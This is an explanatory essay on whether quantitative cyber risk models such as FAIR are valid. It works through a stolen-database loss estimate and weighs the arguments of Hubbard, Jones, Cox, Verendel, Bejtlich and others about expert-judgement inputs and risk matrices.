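# How valid are quantitative cyber risk models, and what do their subjective inputs do to them?

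## How a cyber risk figure is produced

Quantitative cyber risk models estimate how much money an organisation stands to lose from attacks on its computer systems and failures within them, and how likely losses of different sizes are. The main result is usually an expected loss per year. Practitioners call this cyber risk quantification, in contrast to the older practice of grading risks "high", "medium" or "low". *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, a standard from the industry consortium The Open Group, says the figures help organisations decide which risks to treat first, which to accept, and how much to spend on the rest. Boards want cyber risk in the same unit as the other risks they oversee, and insurers need a monetary amount to price a policy.

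The approach dates from early efforts to secure government computing in the United States. Reed (1977), in *Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis*, gave federal agencies a technique for converting estimated costs and losses into "annual loss expectancy" values. The National Bureau of Standards (1979) issued a similar guideline, which used an invented agency as its example and treated the annual figure as fundamental to choosing safeguards. The formula has hardly changed since. Boise State University's *Module 1*, a textbook chapter on security concepts, defines annualised loss expectancy as the yearly rate of an incident multiplied by the loss from one incident. The chapter also notes that the early federal guidelines stressed the importance of risk analysis but gave little guidance on how to do it. The difficulty was, and still is, estimating the rate and the loss.

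### Labels and amounts

The main alternative to a money figure is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An analyst grades a risk on each scale, and the cell where the two grades meet gives the overall rating. This is quick, but it can put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example based on a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or about 52 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top grade for frequency, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible in severity, so the first leak is rated medium and ranks below the second, even though it spills about five times as much fuel.

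The Open Group also objects that an estimate can span two grades. If grade 1 covers probabilities up to 20% and grade 2 covers 21% to 40%, neither grade fits an analyst's estimate of 15% to 35%. It adds that multiplying grades gives a product with no clear meaning, because a 5 is not five times as bad as a 1.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), successor to the National Bureau of Standards, is more accepting of qualitative labels. Its *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), guidance on fitting cyber risk into enterprise risk management, says that an inexpensive but accurate qualitative analysis may suit some organisations. It also warns that misguided methods without supporting data amount to "little more than a guess". That warning applies equally to dollar amounts and labels.

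### The FAIR tree

A yearly rate and a loss are hard to estimate directly, so most schemes break the two numbers into parts. The best known is FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which Jack Jones created. *Modelling cyber risk*, a Risk.net article from 2018 or earlier, describes it as the approach banks most commonly used. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss" and arranges the factors that determine those two quantities in a tree.

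On the frequency side, the analyst separates attempts from successes. A threat event occurs whenever someone or something acts against an asset, and it becomes a loss event only if harm follows. A hacker who attacks a web server and fails has caused a threat event and no loss event. Vulnerability, in FAIR, is the probability that the one turns into the other:

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability

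This differs from everyday security talk, in which a vulnerability is a flaw in software. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) uses "susceptibility" instead.

The chance of an attempted attack is easily confused with the chance of a successful one, as two examples in NIST's guidance show. In one, a health organisation estimates a 70% chance that a criminal group will target it and a 30% chance that the attack would then succeed. It multiplies these to get 21%, which it applies to a loss of $1.3 million to $2.5 million. In the other, security leaders agree on a 60% chance that someone will attack the payroll system, and the analyst multiplies this by the $2 million cost of a successful attack to get $1.2 million, which is correct only if every attack succeeds.

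Each frequency factor is derived from two others. Threat event frequency is how many times a year an attacker comes into contact with the asset, multiplied by the probability that the attacker then acts. Vulnerability is the probability that threat capability exceeds resistance strength. Analysts express capability and strength as percentiles of the whole population of attackers. If attackers were drawn at random from that population and a control stopped everyone up to the 90th percentile, vulnerability would be 10%.

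The other side of the tree deals with cost. Primary loss follows directly from the event: staff time, investigation, replacement equipment, lost production. Secondary loss arises when outsiders such as customers, regulators or the press react, and it may not arise at all. FAIR therefore has a separate factor for how often it does. The standards call this "secondary loss event frequency", though it is a conditional probability. In terms of averages:

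loss magnitude = primary loss + (probability of secondary loss × secondary loss)

Theriot and Gowan (2023), in *Does Decomposing Losses Improve Our Understanding of the Financial Impact*, describe a 2015 breach of 82 million records at the US health insurer Anthem. Anthem spent $281 million on its primary response, then $115 million on secondary response costs such as legal fees and settlement funds, and paid $16 million to a federal regulator. The boundary between primary and secondary costs can be blurred. Credit monitoring for affected customers is a primary cost if the company offers it at once, but a secondary cost if it does so only after litigation. Theriot and Gowan say this is the most common source of misclassification in their data.

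### Where the inputs come from

Analysts can draw on the organisation's own records, data about other organisations, or the opinion of people who know the systems. In an example from the Open Group, a random employee's guess at how many laptops go missing each year is subjective, while impartial observers would accept the IT department's log of missing machines. Few of the factors in the tree have a log like that.

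| Input | Evidence an analyst might use | Usually judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | System logs, incident records, industry reports | Partly; mostly for rare or new attacks |
| Vulnerability | Past attempts against past successes; penetration tests | Usually |
| Threat capability and resistance strength | No direct measurement; percentiles | Almost always |
| Primary loss | Staff hours, invoices, sales data on outages | Partly |
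| Probability and size of secondary loss | Fines and settlements at other firms, legal advice | Usually |

The entry for capability and resistance is close to the framework's own description. The FAIR Institute calls threat capability "an abstract measurement (rather than an empirical one)" and treats resistance strength the same way. Neither standard requires analysts to estimate these two factors. The Open Group advises them to estimate at the highest level of the tree for which decent data exist, and to go lower only when the decision requires it. For example, a firm that has suffered the same minor fraud every year for a decade can count its loss events without estimating attacker percentiles.

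Serious breaches are infrequent, and the Open Group concedes that good data is especially hard to get for infrequent events. It also concedes that many organisations do not measure their losses even when an event occurs. Modellers can use industry data instead, but *Know your cyber blind spots* (Harner, Beck and Fleisher, 2020), a paper from the actuarial firm Milliman, points out that aggregate figures are not guaranteed to fit a particular business with its own technology and habits. Where no loss data exists, according to the paper, modellers turn expert opinion into curves that imitate the shape of historical losses.

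The FAIR Institute is right that the FAIR standard does not require expert estimates or any particular probability curve. Analysts rely on judgement because the records are missing, and they would have to do the same in any other model of the same events.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to estimate its expected annual loss from criminals trying to steal its customer database. It has never had such a theft, so its security staff estimate a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for each of three inputs.

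| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum | PERT mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat events per year | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 2.42 |
| Chance that one succeeds | 5% | 10% | 25% | 11.7% |
| Loss per successful theft | $100,000 | $500,000 | $10 million | $2.02 million |

The last column comes from the PERT distribution, a smooth curve that rises from the minimum to a peak at the most likely value, then falls to the maximum. If *a* is the minimum, *m* the most likely value and *b* the maximum, the mean of the curve is (a + 4m + b)/6. For the loss, the mean is ($100,000 + $2,000,000 + $10,000,000)/6, or about $2.02 million.

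Multiplying the first two means gives a loss event frequency of 0.28 per year, or about one successful theft every three and a half years. Multiplying this frequency by the mean loss gives an annualised loss expectancy of about $569,000.

A manager might instead multiply the three most likely values, which are two attempts, a one-in-ten chance and $500,000, to get $100,000. Both calculations use the same staff's opinions, but their results differ by a factor of almost six.

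The gap comes from lopsided ranges. When the maximum is much further from the most likely value than the minimum is, the mean is higher than the most likely value. The mean is about 1.2 times the most likely value for both threat events and the chance of success, and four times for the loss. Multiplying the three ratios gives 5.7. Nearly all of the difference comes from the $10 million worst case, which has a weight of only one sixth in the formula but contributes $1.67 million of the $2.02 million mean. The $100,000 figure leaves out the rare, expensive thefts that dominate the average, so it is not an estimate of the average annual loss.

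The choice of curve also affects the result. NIST also describes a simpler average that weights the three points equally, which corresponds to a triangular distribution. In NIST's example of a phishing attack costing $35,000, $50,000 or $80,000, the difference is small: equal weights give $55,000 instead of $52,500. For the stolen database, equal weights raise the expected annual loss from $569,000 to about $1.33 million, even though the expert estimates are the same.

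NIST estimates the standard deviation, a measure of spread, as one sixth of the distance between the extremes, which is $7,500 for the phishing attack. The 68% range, one standard deviation either side of the mean, should therefore be $45,000 to $60,000, but NIST's guidance gives it as $39,000 to $66,000.

Multiplying averages also requires that the inputs be independent, so that a year with many attempts is no more likely than another to bring costly or successful ones. The Open Group builds this assumption into FAIR. Harner and colleagues reject it for attackers who plan. A state-backed group might launch many minor attacks to gather information and lull the defenders, then follow them with a single severe one. Frequency and severity are then not independent, because both are part of one strategy.

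### What a simulation adds

The expected loss of $569,000 is an average, and the company is unlikely to lose that amount in any given year. To see the spread of possible years, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. For each simulated year, the computer draws a number of attempts per year and a chance of success from their PERT curves, and multiplies them to get a rate of thefts. It then draws a whole number of thefts for the year, usually from a Poisson distribution with that rate, which is the standard distribution for counts of independent events. Finally, it draws a loss for each theft and adds up the losses. After many thousands of simulated years, the average annual loss settles near the $569,000 given by the formula.

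The simulation also shows how much annual losses vary. In this example, about three in four simulated years have no theft and no loss. Losses exceed $1 million in roughly 17% of years and $5 million in about 2%. A loss exceedance curve plots such probabilities against the size of the loss. It can help a company judge whether a $5 million insurance policy would be large enough, which an average cannot.

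The Open Group lists several single numbers that an analyst might report from a simulation. In this run, the average annual loss is $569,000, the most likely annual loss is zero, and the 90th percentile, which losses exceed one year in ten, is a little over $2 million. All three are correct summaries, but a budget holder who hears only one will get a very different idea of the problem from one who hears another.

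Converting the result back into a label hides the differences between estimates again. On an example scale from the same standard, any average annual loss between $100,000 and $999,999 is "moderate", so the careful estimate of $569,000 and the hasty estimate of $100,000 get the same label.

### Validity, reliability, precision and calibration

Four properties of the $569,000 are easy to confuse.

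A risk figure is reliable if it can be reproduced. The calculation is reliable because two analysts who apply the PERT formula to the table above will get the same answer. The inputs may not be reliable, since a second group of security staff could well give a different worst case.

Precision is how narrow a statement is. The unrounded result, $568,588, is far more precise than its inputs justify. The Open Group tells analysts to report no more significant digits than the least precise input has. Several of the inputs here have only one significant digit, so the figure to report is about $600,000.

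Calibration is how closely an expert's confidence matches how often they are right. If an expert is well calibrated, about nine in ten of their 90% ranges should contain the true value. To test whether an expert is 90% confident in a range, The Open Group uses a method from the writer Douglas Hubbard. The expert chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and spinning a wheel that has a 90% chance of paying $1,000. An expert who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range, which means the range is too narrow.

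The Open Group's minimum and maximum are the ends of a 90% range, so the true value should fall below the minimum 5% of the time and above the maximum 5% of the time. A PERT curve treats its minimum and maximum as absolute limits. In the worked example, if the company's experts meant $10 million as the top of a 90% range and the analyst entered it directly as the PERT maximum, the model would leave out the worst 5% of thefts. Software can convert one kind of range into the other, but only if someone notices that they differ.

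Validity is whether a figure tracks what it is meant to measure, here the company's actual exposure to loss. A figure can be reliable, precise and well calibrated without being valid. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy gives consistent, precise readings, and its owner may be well calibrated about what it will show tomorrow, but the weight it shows is wrong.

Checking a cyber risk model against experience is hard. With the inputs in the table, the company has about a 76% chance of a year without a theft. If the most likely values were the true ones, the chance would be 82%. A year without a theft, or even three, does almost nothing to show which set of inputs is right, although the expected losses differ nearly sixfold. Jones, in the FAIR Institute's *FAIR vs. Proprietary Cyber Risk Analysis Models*, says that comparing results with real losses would be the ideal test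 but is extremely difficult in this field, because no single organisation has enough losses for meaningful statistics and organisations are reluctant to share their data. He adds that this is starting to change. NIST recommends that organisations track forecasts against outcomes, a discipline it describes as common in finance but "rarely applied in cybersecurity".

### Three views of the figure

People who understand how the $569,000 estimate was produced still disagree about how useful it is. FAIR's supporters hold that structured judgement is good enough to base decisions on. A manager has to set a budget with or without data, and supporters think explicit ranges from trained estimators are a better basis for it than a coloured risk matrix.

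A second camp argues that nobody has shown that security can be measured this way, and that calculations based on opinions only produce more opinions. *Modelling cyber risk* quotes a similar doubt from Rohan Amin, then chief information security officer at JP Morgan, who described modelling a bank's expected loss from a particular cyber event as "at best, a guess".

The third view is that models should start from recorded losses. Theriot and Gowan do this with 2,983 data breaches extracted from a commercial database of 17,796 cyber events. They keep FAIR's categories but replace the experts with regression, so a person can accept the categories and still distrust the expert estimates usually used with them.

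These positions make different predictions, which can be checked against evidence. If structured judgement is good enough, trained experts' ranges should contain the true value about as often as the experts say. If recorded losses are the better foundation, models built on them should explain much of the variation in breach costs. If security can be measured at all, organisations that score well should later have fewer or smaller incidents than those that score badly.

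## The case for numbers built on expert judgement

Jack Jones and Jack Freund, who wrote the main textbook on FAIR, are among the best-known defenders of figures built on expert estimates. Douglas Hubbard, a measurement consultant, and Richard Seiersen, then a security executive at GE Healthcare, wrote another influential defence, *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016). They call FAIR a possible step in the right direction and give Jones several pages of the book.

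### A label is also an estimate

In the FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just Guessing?*, Jones argues that a security team cannot fix everything, so it has to choose what to fix by comparing risks, which requires some kind of measurement. He concludes that an analyst who calls a weak control a "medium" risk has already measured it, using a private mental model of the attackers, the defences and the damage that nobody else can inspect.

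In the FAIR Institute's *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, an analyst describes a recurring conversation with sceptics who call the estimates guesswork. The analyst asks whether they have ever consulted business staff about lost revenue or the number of people needed to respond to an incident. They have not, so the analyst asks, "Then how are you selecting a risk rating now?", which usually ends the argument. The sceptics' ratings therefore have no better foundation than the analyst's estimates, though those estimates could still be poor.

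Hubbard and Seiersen respond similarly to complaints about missing data, arguing that a team without the data to put a probability on a breach also lacks the data to grade it 4 out of 5. They propose that the same experts use the same knowledge but write "a 10% chance in the next 12 months" instead of "unlikely", and "$1 million to $8 million" instead of "severe".

One respondent to Hubbard and Seiersen's survey of 171 security specialists asked how it would help to tell a board that an unpatched server could cost between $0 and $500 million. Hubbard and Seiersen reply that a risk matrix would not narrow that range. The analyst would probably put the whole range in one cell, and the board would never learn how uncertain the estimate was.

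A dollar figure can mislead a board too, because it looks like something from the accounts. Jones himself warns in the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones FAIRCON Message to Cyber Risk Management Profession* that analysts can easily produce numbers that "look reasonable to the uninitiated" but that nobody can defend.

### Reducing uncertainty

Hubbard and Seiersen define measurement as "a quantitatively expressed reduction of uncertainty based on one or more observations", so a measurement need not be an exact number. They treat probability as a description of what a person knows. A penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a system, changes the analyst's uncertainty about the system without changing the system itself. On this view, a shortage of data is a reason to use probabilities, since someone with perfect information would not need them.

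They also argue that small samples are more informative than people expect. If a company asks five randomly chosen firms what their last breach cost, there is a 93.75% chance that the median cost across all such firms lies between the lowest and highest answers. The range misses the median only if all five answers fall above it or all five fall below it. Each has a 1 in 32 chance, which leaves 30/32, or 93.75%. This works for the median, but annualised loss expectancy depends on the mean, which a few enormous breaches can pull far above all five answers.

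In the FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just "Guessing"?*, Jones makes the case for ranges with a question he puts to audiences. He asks someone to estimate his height. The person says about six feet, but will not bet $1,000 on it. Asked for a range they would bet their life on, they offer something like one inch to ten feet, though they have learned nothing new about his height. This range is accurate because it contains his true height, but it is too imprecise for designing a doorway. With more thought, they might narrow it to between five and a half and six and a half feet.

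Jones wants experts to give breach estimates as ranges wide enough to reflect what they don't know. In *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says*, a Risk.net report, he tells banks to "get over this notion of precision". A manager who sees a wide range can be cautious or pay for better information. A rating of "medium" doesn't show whether the analyst was thinking of the best case or the worst case.

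Height is an easy example, though, because everyone in the audience has seen thousands of people and a tape measure can settle the question. Jones grants that cyber events are different but says the differences do not matter in the end. Hubbard and Seiersen more carefully describe an expert's first estimate as a starting point, to be updated as evidence arrives. They say it is not yet a measurement in their sense, because no new observation has reduced the uncertainty. By that standard, the $569,000 expected loss in the worked example records what the company's staff believe and is not yet a measurement.

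### Breaking up the question

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the cost of a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable to its users. Hubbard and Seiersen would ask how long the outage would last, how many people it would affect and what each lost hour would cost per person, rather than ask for the total. A computer then multiplies the estimates, which people do badly in their heads. Splitting the question also makes the answer easier to challenge, because a finance manager can dispute the hourly cost without knowing anything about hacking.

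The evidence they cite comes from experiments by the decision researchers Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong. Some participants estimated directly how many pairs of men's trousers the United States made in a year. Others instead estimated the number of men, how many pairs each bought and the share made abroad. For the most uncertain quantities, splitting the question cut the error by a factor of as much as 10 or even 100. It helped little with easier questions, such as the circumference of a coin.

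Hubbard and Seiersen warn that splitting an estimate into parts can make it worse if people know the parts no better than the whole. This is a problem for the lowest branches of the FAIR tree, because an analyst who has only a vague idea how often attacks succeed is unlikely to have a clearer idea of the attackers' skill percentiles.

### Calibration training

The method needs well-calibrated experts. Few people are well calibrated without training, so Hubbard and Seiersen prescribe a course of practice.

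Calibration training begins with trivia questions, such as when Isaac Newton was born or how tall the world's tallest building is. Trainees answer each one with a lower and an upper bound that they are 90% sure contain the right answer. Someone who knows little about the subject can still do well by giving a wide range. On a ten-question test, a well-calibrated person's ranges should contain the right answer nine times on average, but Hubbard finds that most people start with four or five. Ten questions are enough to detect calibration this poor, because a well-calibrated person would score five or less only about once in 611 tests.

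Trainees see their results and try again with new questions. Trivia is useful for this because the answers are available at once. Hubbard and Seiersen cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argue that people learn from experience only if feedback is regular, quick and unambiguous. A security analyst who estimates the chance of a major breach may wait years for any feedback.

Trainees also practise the equivalent-bet test, the choice between a range and a prize wheel described earlier. Suppose a trainee says Newton was born between 1650 and 1700 but would rather spin the wheel. The trainee widens the range, perhaps to 1600–1700, and faces the choice again. A trainee who prefers to bet on the range is more than 90% sure and should narrow it. The test ends when the two bets seem equally attractive. Newton was born in 1642 or 1643, depending on the calendar, so the trainee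 was right to widen the range.

In *Improve Your Estimations with the Equivalent Bet Test*, Martin-Vegue (2019) traces the technique to a 1975 paper by the decision scientists Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel von Holstein. Freund and Jones also recommend it in the *Measurement* chapter of their FAIR textbook.

Hubbard and Seiersen say that 85% to 90% of experts are calibrated by the end of the course. Each expert then works alone through a list of events that could affect the company, giving each event a probability for a fixed period and a 90% range for the loss. The analyst averages the answers after checking that everyone understood the questions in the same way. Hubbard and Seiersen have seen one expert give an event a 5% chance of happening in a year while another said it was certain to happen every day.

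### The case against the risk matrix

The main mathematical criticism of risk matrices comes from Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst who set it out in 2008. The fuel leaks described earlier are one of his examples. Hubbard and Seiersen apply his argument to a matrix promoted by a large consulting firm:

| Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $9 million | $4.5 million | Medium |
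| 60% | $2 million | $1.2 million | High |
| 2% | $10 million | $200,000 | Medium |
| 20% | $100 million | $20 million | Medium |

The first two risks come out in the wrong order. Both losses fall in the $1 million to $10 million band, so the matrix treats $9 million and $2 million the same. Yet it separates 50% from 60%, a smaller difference, because a boundary happens to lie there. The last two risks share a cell, although one has a hundred times the expected loss of the other. Moving the boundaries would fix these errors but create similar ones elsewhere.

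Cox also argues that a matrix can be worse than useless if likely events tend to cause small losses and unlikely events large ones. In an invented example, a company splits probability at 50% and loss at $500,000. It rates a risk "low" if it falls in the lower half on both scales, and "medium" if it falls in the upper half on only one. Suppose that across all the company's risks, each extra ten percentage points of probability goes with $100,000 less in losses, and that two of these risks are a 65% chance of losing $100,000 and a 40% chance of losing $350,000. The first is "medium", with an expected loss of $65,000, and the second is "low", with an expected loss of $140,000. Every "medium" risk on this pattern has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one, so the matrix always ranks such a pair in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

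Matrices can also misrank risks when probability and impact are independent of each other, as Eight to Late (2009) explains. But Cox, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, says matrices can be "very useful" when the more probable events are also the more damaging ones, though he adds that the opposite pattern may be common. Much of cybersecurity probably follows the opposite pattern, with frequent minor incidents and rare disasters.

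People also use the labels inconsistently. Hubbard and Seiersen describe a study in which the psychologist David Budescu asked 223 students and staff at the University of Illinois to interpret phrases from a climate report. Even with a guideline defining "very unlikely" as less than 10%, their interpretations of the phrase ranged from 3% to 75%. Hubbard also collected about 2,000 cyber risk scores from five organisations and found that 76% of them fell on two values of a five-point scale, so a five-by-five matrix filled in that way works more like a two-by-two.

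Cox's examples assume that the true probabilities and losses are known. If experts misjudge a loss by a factor of four, they can rank the $4.5 million and $1.2 million risks in the wrong order even when they estimate in dollars. The matrix discards information, and how much that matters depends on how accurate the information was.

### When a range is good enough

An uncertain figure can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a control costs $200,000 a year and would halve the $569,000 expected loss from the worked example, saving about $284,500 a year on average. Hubbard and Seiersen calculate the return on a control as the reduction in expected loss divided by the cost, minus one, which gives 42% here.

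The control pays for itself as long as the expected loss without it is above $400,000. The table shows how far each estimate could move, with the others unchanged, before the conclusion changed.

| Estimate | Value used | The control stops paying if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely number of attempts per year | 2 | Below about 0.9 |
| Most likely chance of success | 10% | No value above the 5% minimum |
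| Most likely loss per theft | $500,000 | No value above the $100,000 minimum |
| Worst-case loss per theft | $10 million | Below about $6.4 million |
| Reduction in losses from the control | 50% | Below about 35% |

If the staff disagree about whether the worst case is $7 million or $20 million, they don't need to settle it, because the control is worth buying either way. If one of them thinks it is $3 million, the company knows to investigate the worst-case estimate.

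Smaller errors can still change the result when they combine. Suppose the most likely number of attempts is 1.5 instead of 2, the most likely chance of success is 8% instead of 10%, and the worst case is $8 million. The control would still be worth its cost after any one of these changes, but all three together cut the expected loss to about $362,000, and the control no longer pays for itself.

An average also leaves out how much risk the company is willing to take. Hubbard and Seiersen recommend asking executives, and in their sample interview an executive accepts a 10% chance per year of losing more than $5 million. In the worked example that chance is about 2%, so this executive could accept the risk without the control, even though the control would save money on average.

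### Better than a heat map?

Hubbard and Seiersen's main reply to critics is that a flaw in a quantitative model is no reason to go back to a heat map (a coloured risk matrix) if the heat map has worse flaws. They illustrate this with an old joke about two hikers and a bear, in which one hiker puts on running shoes because he only has to outrun the other.

This claim compares two methods, so the evidence for it must compare them too. Hubbard and Seiersen say that a risk method "works" if it measurably reduces risk relative to alternatives that use the same resources. A direct test would randomly assign business units to one of the two methods, give them equal budgets and compare their losses over several years. Hubbard and Seiersen say that no peer-reviewed journal had published an industry-wide experiment of this kind when they wrote, and they consider one impractical. A cheaper test would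 give two teams the same information about the same systems, then check whose ranking better matched the next year's outages and other frequent incidents.

They rely instead on research into the separate components of a risk method, most of it from other fields. The largest body of work, begun by the psychologist Paul Meehl in the 1950s, found that simple statistical models usually match or beat expert judgement. Those models used historical data, so the finding supports building models from recorded losses more than putting expert estimates into FAIR. Hubbard and Seiersen themselves prefer models based on historical data where it exists.

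Their closest comparison comes from NASA, where quantitative estimates of project costs and schedules had less than half the error of estimates by scientists and engineers using the agency's five-by-five matrix. This is evidence against using a matrix, but the quantitative method also drew on historical data. The comparison therefore does not show how the two methods would perform if both relied on expert opinion alone, as they often do in cybersecurity.

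Hubbard and Seiersen also warn of an "analysis placebo", in which extra analysis makes people more confident without making them more accurate. In one experiment they cite, people trained to detect lies became more confident but performed worse than untrained people. The warning applies to their own methods too, because a team that has spent two days on calibration and simulation will probably trust its figure more, whether or not the figure has improved.

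Jones claims more than this evidence supports. In the FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just Guessing Part 3 of 3*, he writes that quantification with calibrated estimates is "always going to represent a meaningful improvement" over qualitative ratings. He was responding to readers who thought nobody had proved this empirically, but he offers no data. Elsewhere, he suggests that users examine a model's logic, mathematics and data sources because it is so difficult to check forecasts against losses. Users can identify a bad model this way, but they cannot establish that a plausible one is better than a heat map.

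Several of the advocates also have a financial interest in these methods. Jones co-founded RiskLens, a company that sold software based on FAIR. Hubbard runs a consulting firm, and the FAIR Institute's *What Is Calibrated Estimation in Cyber Risk?* advertised a paid calibration course he taught before the 2022 FAIR conference. His clients and trainees supplied much of the book's data on cybersecurity experts. This is a reason to want independent tests, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

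A method's wide use cannot replace such tests. The abstract for a conference talk by Jones describes FAIR as "tested in practice" and adopted by 40% of the Fortune 1000, but risk matrices are also popular, with 61% of respondents in Hubbard and Seiersen's survey saying they used them.

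## The case that such numbers do not measure security

Methods other than FAIR also lack tests. In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel surveyed much of the research on quantifying security published between 1981 and 2008. He concluded that the validity of most of the methods was "still strikingly unclear".

### Three decades of methods

Verendel sorted the work by its perspective on security, what it tried to quantify, its assumptions and how it was validated. The worked example of the stolen database takes an economic perspective and quantifies expected loss. Its main assumption is that the inputs are independent, and nobody has validated the model.

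Verendel found that researchers had borrowed techniques from computer science, economics and reliability theory, the study of how often equipment fails. He found that they had also adopted many of those fields' assumptions without good evidence that they hold for real systems under attack, and had rarely compared the methods with data.

The hypothesis in Verendel's title is that "security can correctly be represented with quantitative information". He calls it weak because little evidence supports it, but stresses that he is "not attempting to reject modeling or quantification as a fundamentally good idea". An untested method may work well, but he warns organisations about depending on one without knowing whether it does.

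A manager could make a poor decision even with a correct estimate. *Some Problems in Quantified Security* (Verendel, 2010) cites experiments in behavioural economics in which people given probabilities and losses did not always use them rationally.

Adam Shostack, a writer on security, replied in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (2010) that "security" was too broad a target. He said he would also dispute a claim that numbers can correctly represent health, even though many aspects of health can be usefully measured. He added that a measure can be useful without being correct, and suggested testing narrower claims, such as whether quantification can make breaches of confidentiality less bad.

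This reply helps defend the $569,000 estimate, which covers money lost to one kind of theft, not security as a whole. A life insurer can likewise price policies without an overall measure of health. But the insurer can check its prices against death records, and Shostack's narrower claims need evidence as much as the broad claim does.

A reader commenting on Shostack's post under the name Cormac predicted that if Verendel repeated the survey in 2019, he would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Cyber-Physical Systems* (AlHarmali, Ali and colleagues, 2024) fits that prediction. It reviewed 28 methods published between 2014 and 2023 for systems in which computers control physical equipment, such as power grids, ships and cars.

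| How the researchers demonstrated the method | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| Case study drawing on simulated or test-bed attacks | 15 |
| Case study drawing on the researchers' own knowledge | 10 |
| Application to a real system | 3 |

The three teams that worked on real systems assessed them once and never compared their assessments with later attacks. AlHarmali and colleagues found no thorough evaluation of validity or reliability for any of the 28 methods. Most of the researchers had shown only that their method could be applied. Twelve of the methods relied at least partly on the judgement of security experts, system owners or the researchers themselves.

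The review covers one branch of the field, and its selection favours new methods. AlHarmali and colleagues chose the 28 papers from 275 candidates for how much they contributed, after excluding those that repeated official standards. The result may not apply to established methods such as FAIR, which have had more time to be tested.

### Bejtlich's objection to FAIR

Richard Bejtlich had already raised a similar objection to FAIR in particular. *More Thoughts on FAIR* (2007), a post on his security blog, TaoSecurity, compares FAIR with Newton's second law, F = ma, in which force equals mass times acceleration. Measuring force this way requires two things. Accurate values of mass and acceleration must produce an accurate value of force, which Bejtlich calls the "reality check", and those values must come from somewhere better than the user's imagination, which he calls the "input check".

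Bejtlich was undecided whether FAIR passed the reality check. He thought it failed the input check because he had seen no sign that it required anything but arbitrary inputs.

Bejtlich had used a similar formula himself, risk = vulnerability × threat × impact, and he defended it as a way to show the direction in which risk changes. If the threat falls and nothing else changes, risk falls. A teacher can use F = ma in the same way to explain why a heavier object hurts more when it hits someone, without calculating any force. In Bejtlich's view, a model can show how factors relate without measuring them.

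The difference matters when the company in the worked example decides whether to buy its $200,000 control. If the control halves the chance of a successful theft, it halves the expected loss whatever the other inputs are, but it saves as much as it costs only if the original expected loss is large enough.

The upper part of the FAIR tree passes the reality check more easily than the comparison with Newton suggests, because it is true by definition. The number of loss events equals the number of attempts times the share that succeed, just as distance equals average speed times time, whereas Newton's law could have turned out to be false. FAIR could be wrong lower in the tree, where analysts compare the skill of attackers with the strength of a control, and in its assumption that the factors are independent.

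Bejtlich complained that FAIR's users had no historical evidence for their inputs, and that without it their judgement was not really expert. He did not object to expert judgement as such, and cited a 1970s study of nuclear reactor safety in which Norman Rasmussen and a team of about sixty people estimated accident probabilities by combining judgement with historical evidence.

One commenter on the TaoSecurity post answered that inputs are not arbitrary if people give their honest best guesses. The commenter said FAIR helps draw out what experts know and turn it into an estimate, which will be as valid as their knowledge. John Rodenbiker, another commenter, replied that the industry knew too little for its guesses to be "distinguishable from arbitrary input".

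They disagree about how much security experts know, which researchers can test. A defender of FAIR in the same discussion suggested judging its probabilities by their calibration, as one would judge a weather forecaster's.

### Attackers respond to defences

Attackers may well respond to a stronger defence with a new kind of attack, whereas storms do not change in response to a stronger bridge. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) quotes several researchers on this point. One of them, the security specialist Dan Geer, thinks these "sentient opponents" may set cybersecurity apart from every other field.

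Louis Anthony Cox, whose criticism of risk matrices is part of the case for dollar figures, also criticises the formula that usually replaces those matrices. *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (Oltramari and Kott, 2018) quotes his objection that numbers made by multiplying probability and consequence "do not model the planning, learning, and adaptive replanning of intelligent attackers".

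Suppose the company in the worked example buys the control that halves the chance that an attempt succeeds. The calculation keeps the number of attempts at 2.42 a year, so the expected loss halves. If the criminals respond by trying twice as often, the expected loss does not change. If they switch to an easier target, it falls by more than half. The control pays for itself as long as attempts rise by less than about 30%. An analyst who does not know how the criminals will react cannot tell whether the estimated saving is too high or too low.

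FAIR's percentiles also shift when attackers adapt. Suppose a control stops all but the most skilled 10% of attackers. If 100 attackers chosen at random each try once, ten succeed. If half of the 90 unskilled attackers then learn that they are wasting their time and stop, 55 attempts remain and ten still succeed. Vulnerability has risen from 10% to 18%, although the control hasn't changed. An analyst who notices the drop in attempts but keeps the 10% will predict five or six losses instead of ten.

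Oltramari and Kott claim that practitioners have already abandoned likelihood and impact for this reason. They analysed 34 posts from a website for security professionals, each describing a specific risk. In 78% of them, the writer described a flaw and a way to exploit it. None put a number on the likelihood of the final outcome or assessed the extent of the damage. This is thin evidence, because people who visit a website to discuss software flaws will naturally describe them, and how they describe risks does not show that likelihood cannot be estimated.

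Herley and van Oorschot reject the idea that security can't be studied scientifically because attackers adapt. They note that biologists study pathogens that evolve, and that military systems have to withstand enemies. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) adds that changing tactics usually costs an attacker something. An attacker with perfect knowledge and no costs would be hard to model, but Herley considers probabilities very useful in models where attackers have realistic limits.

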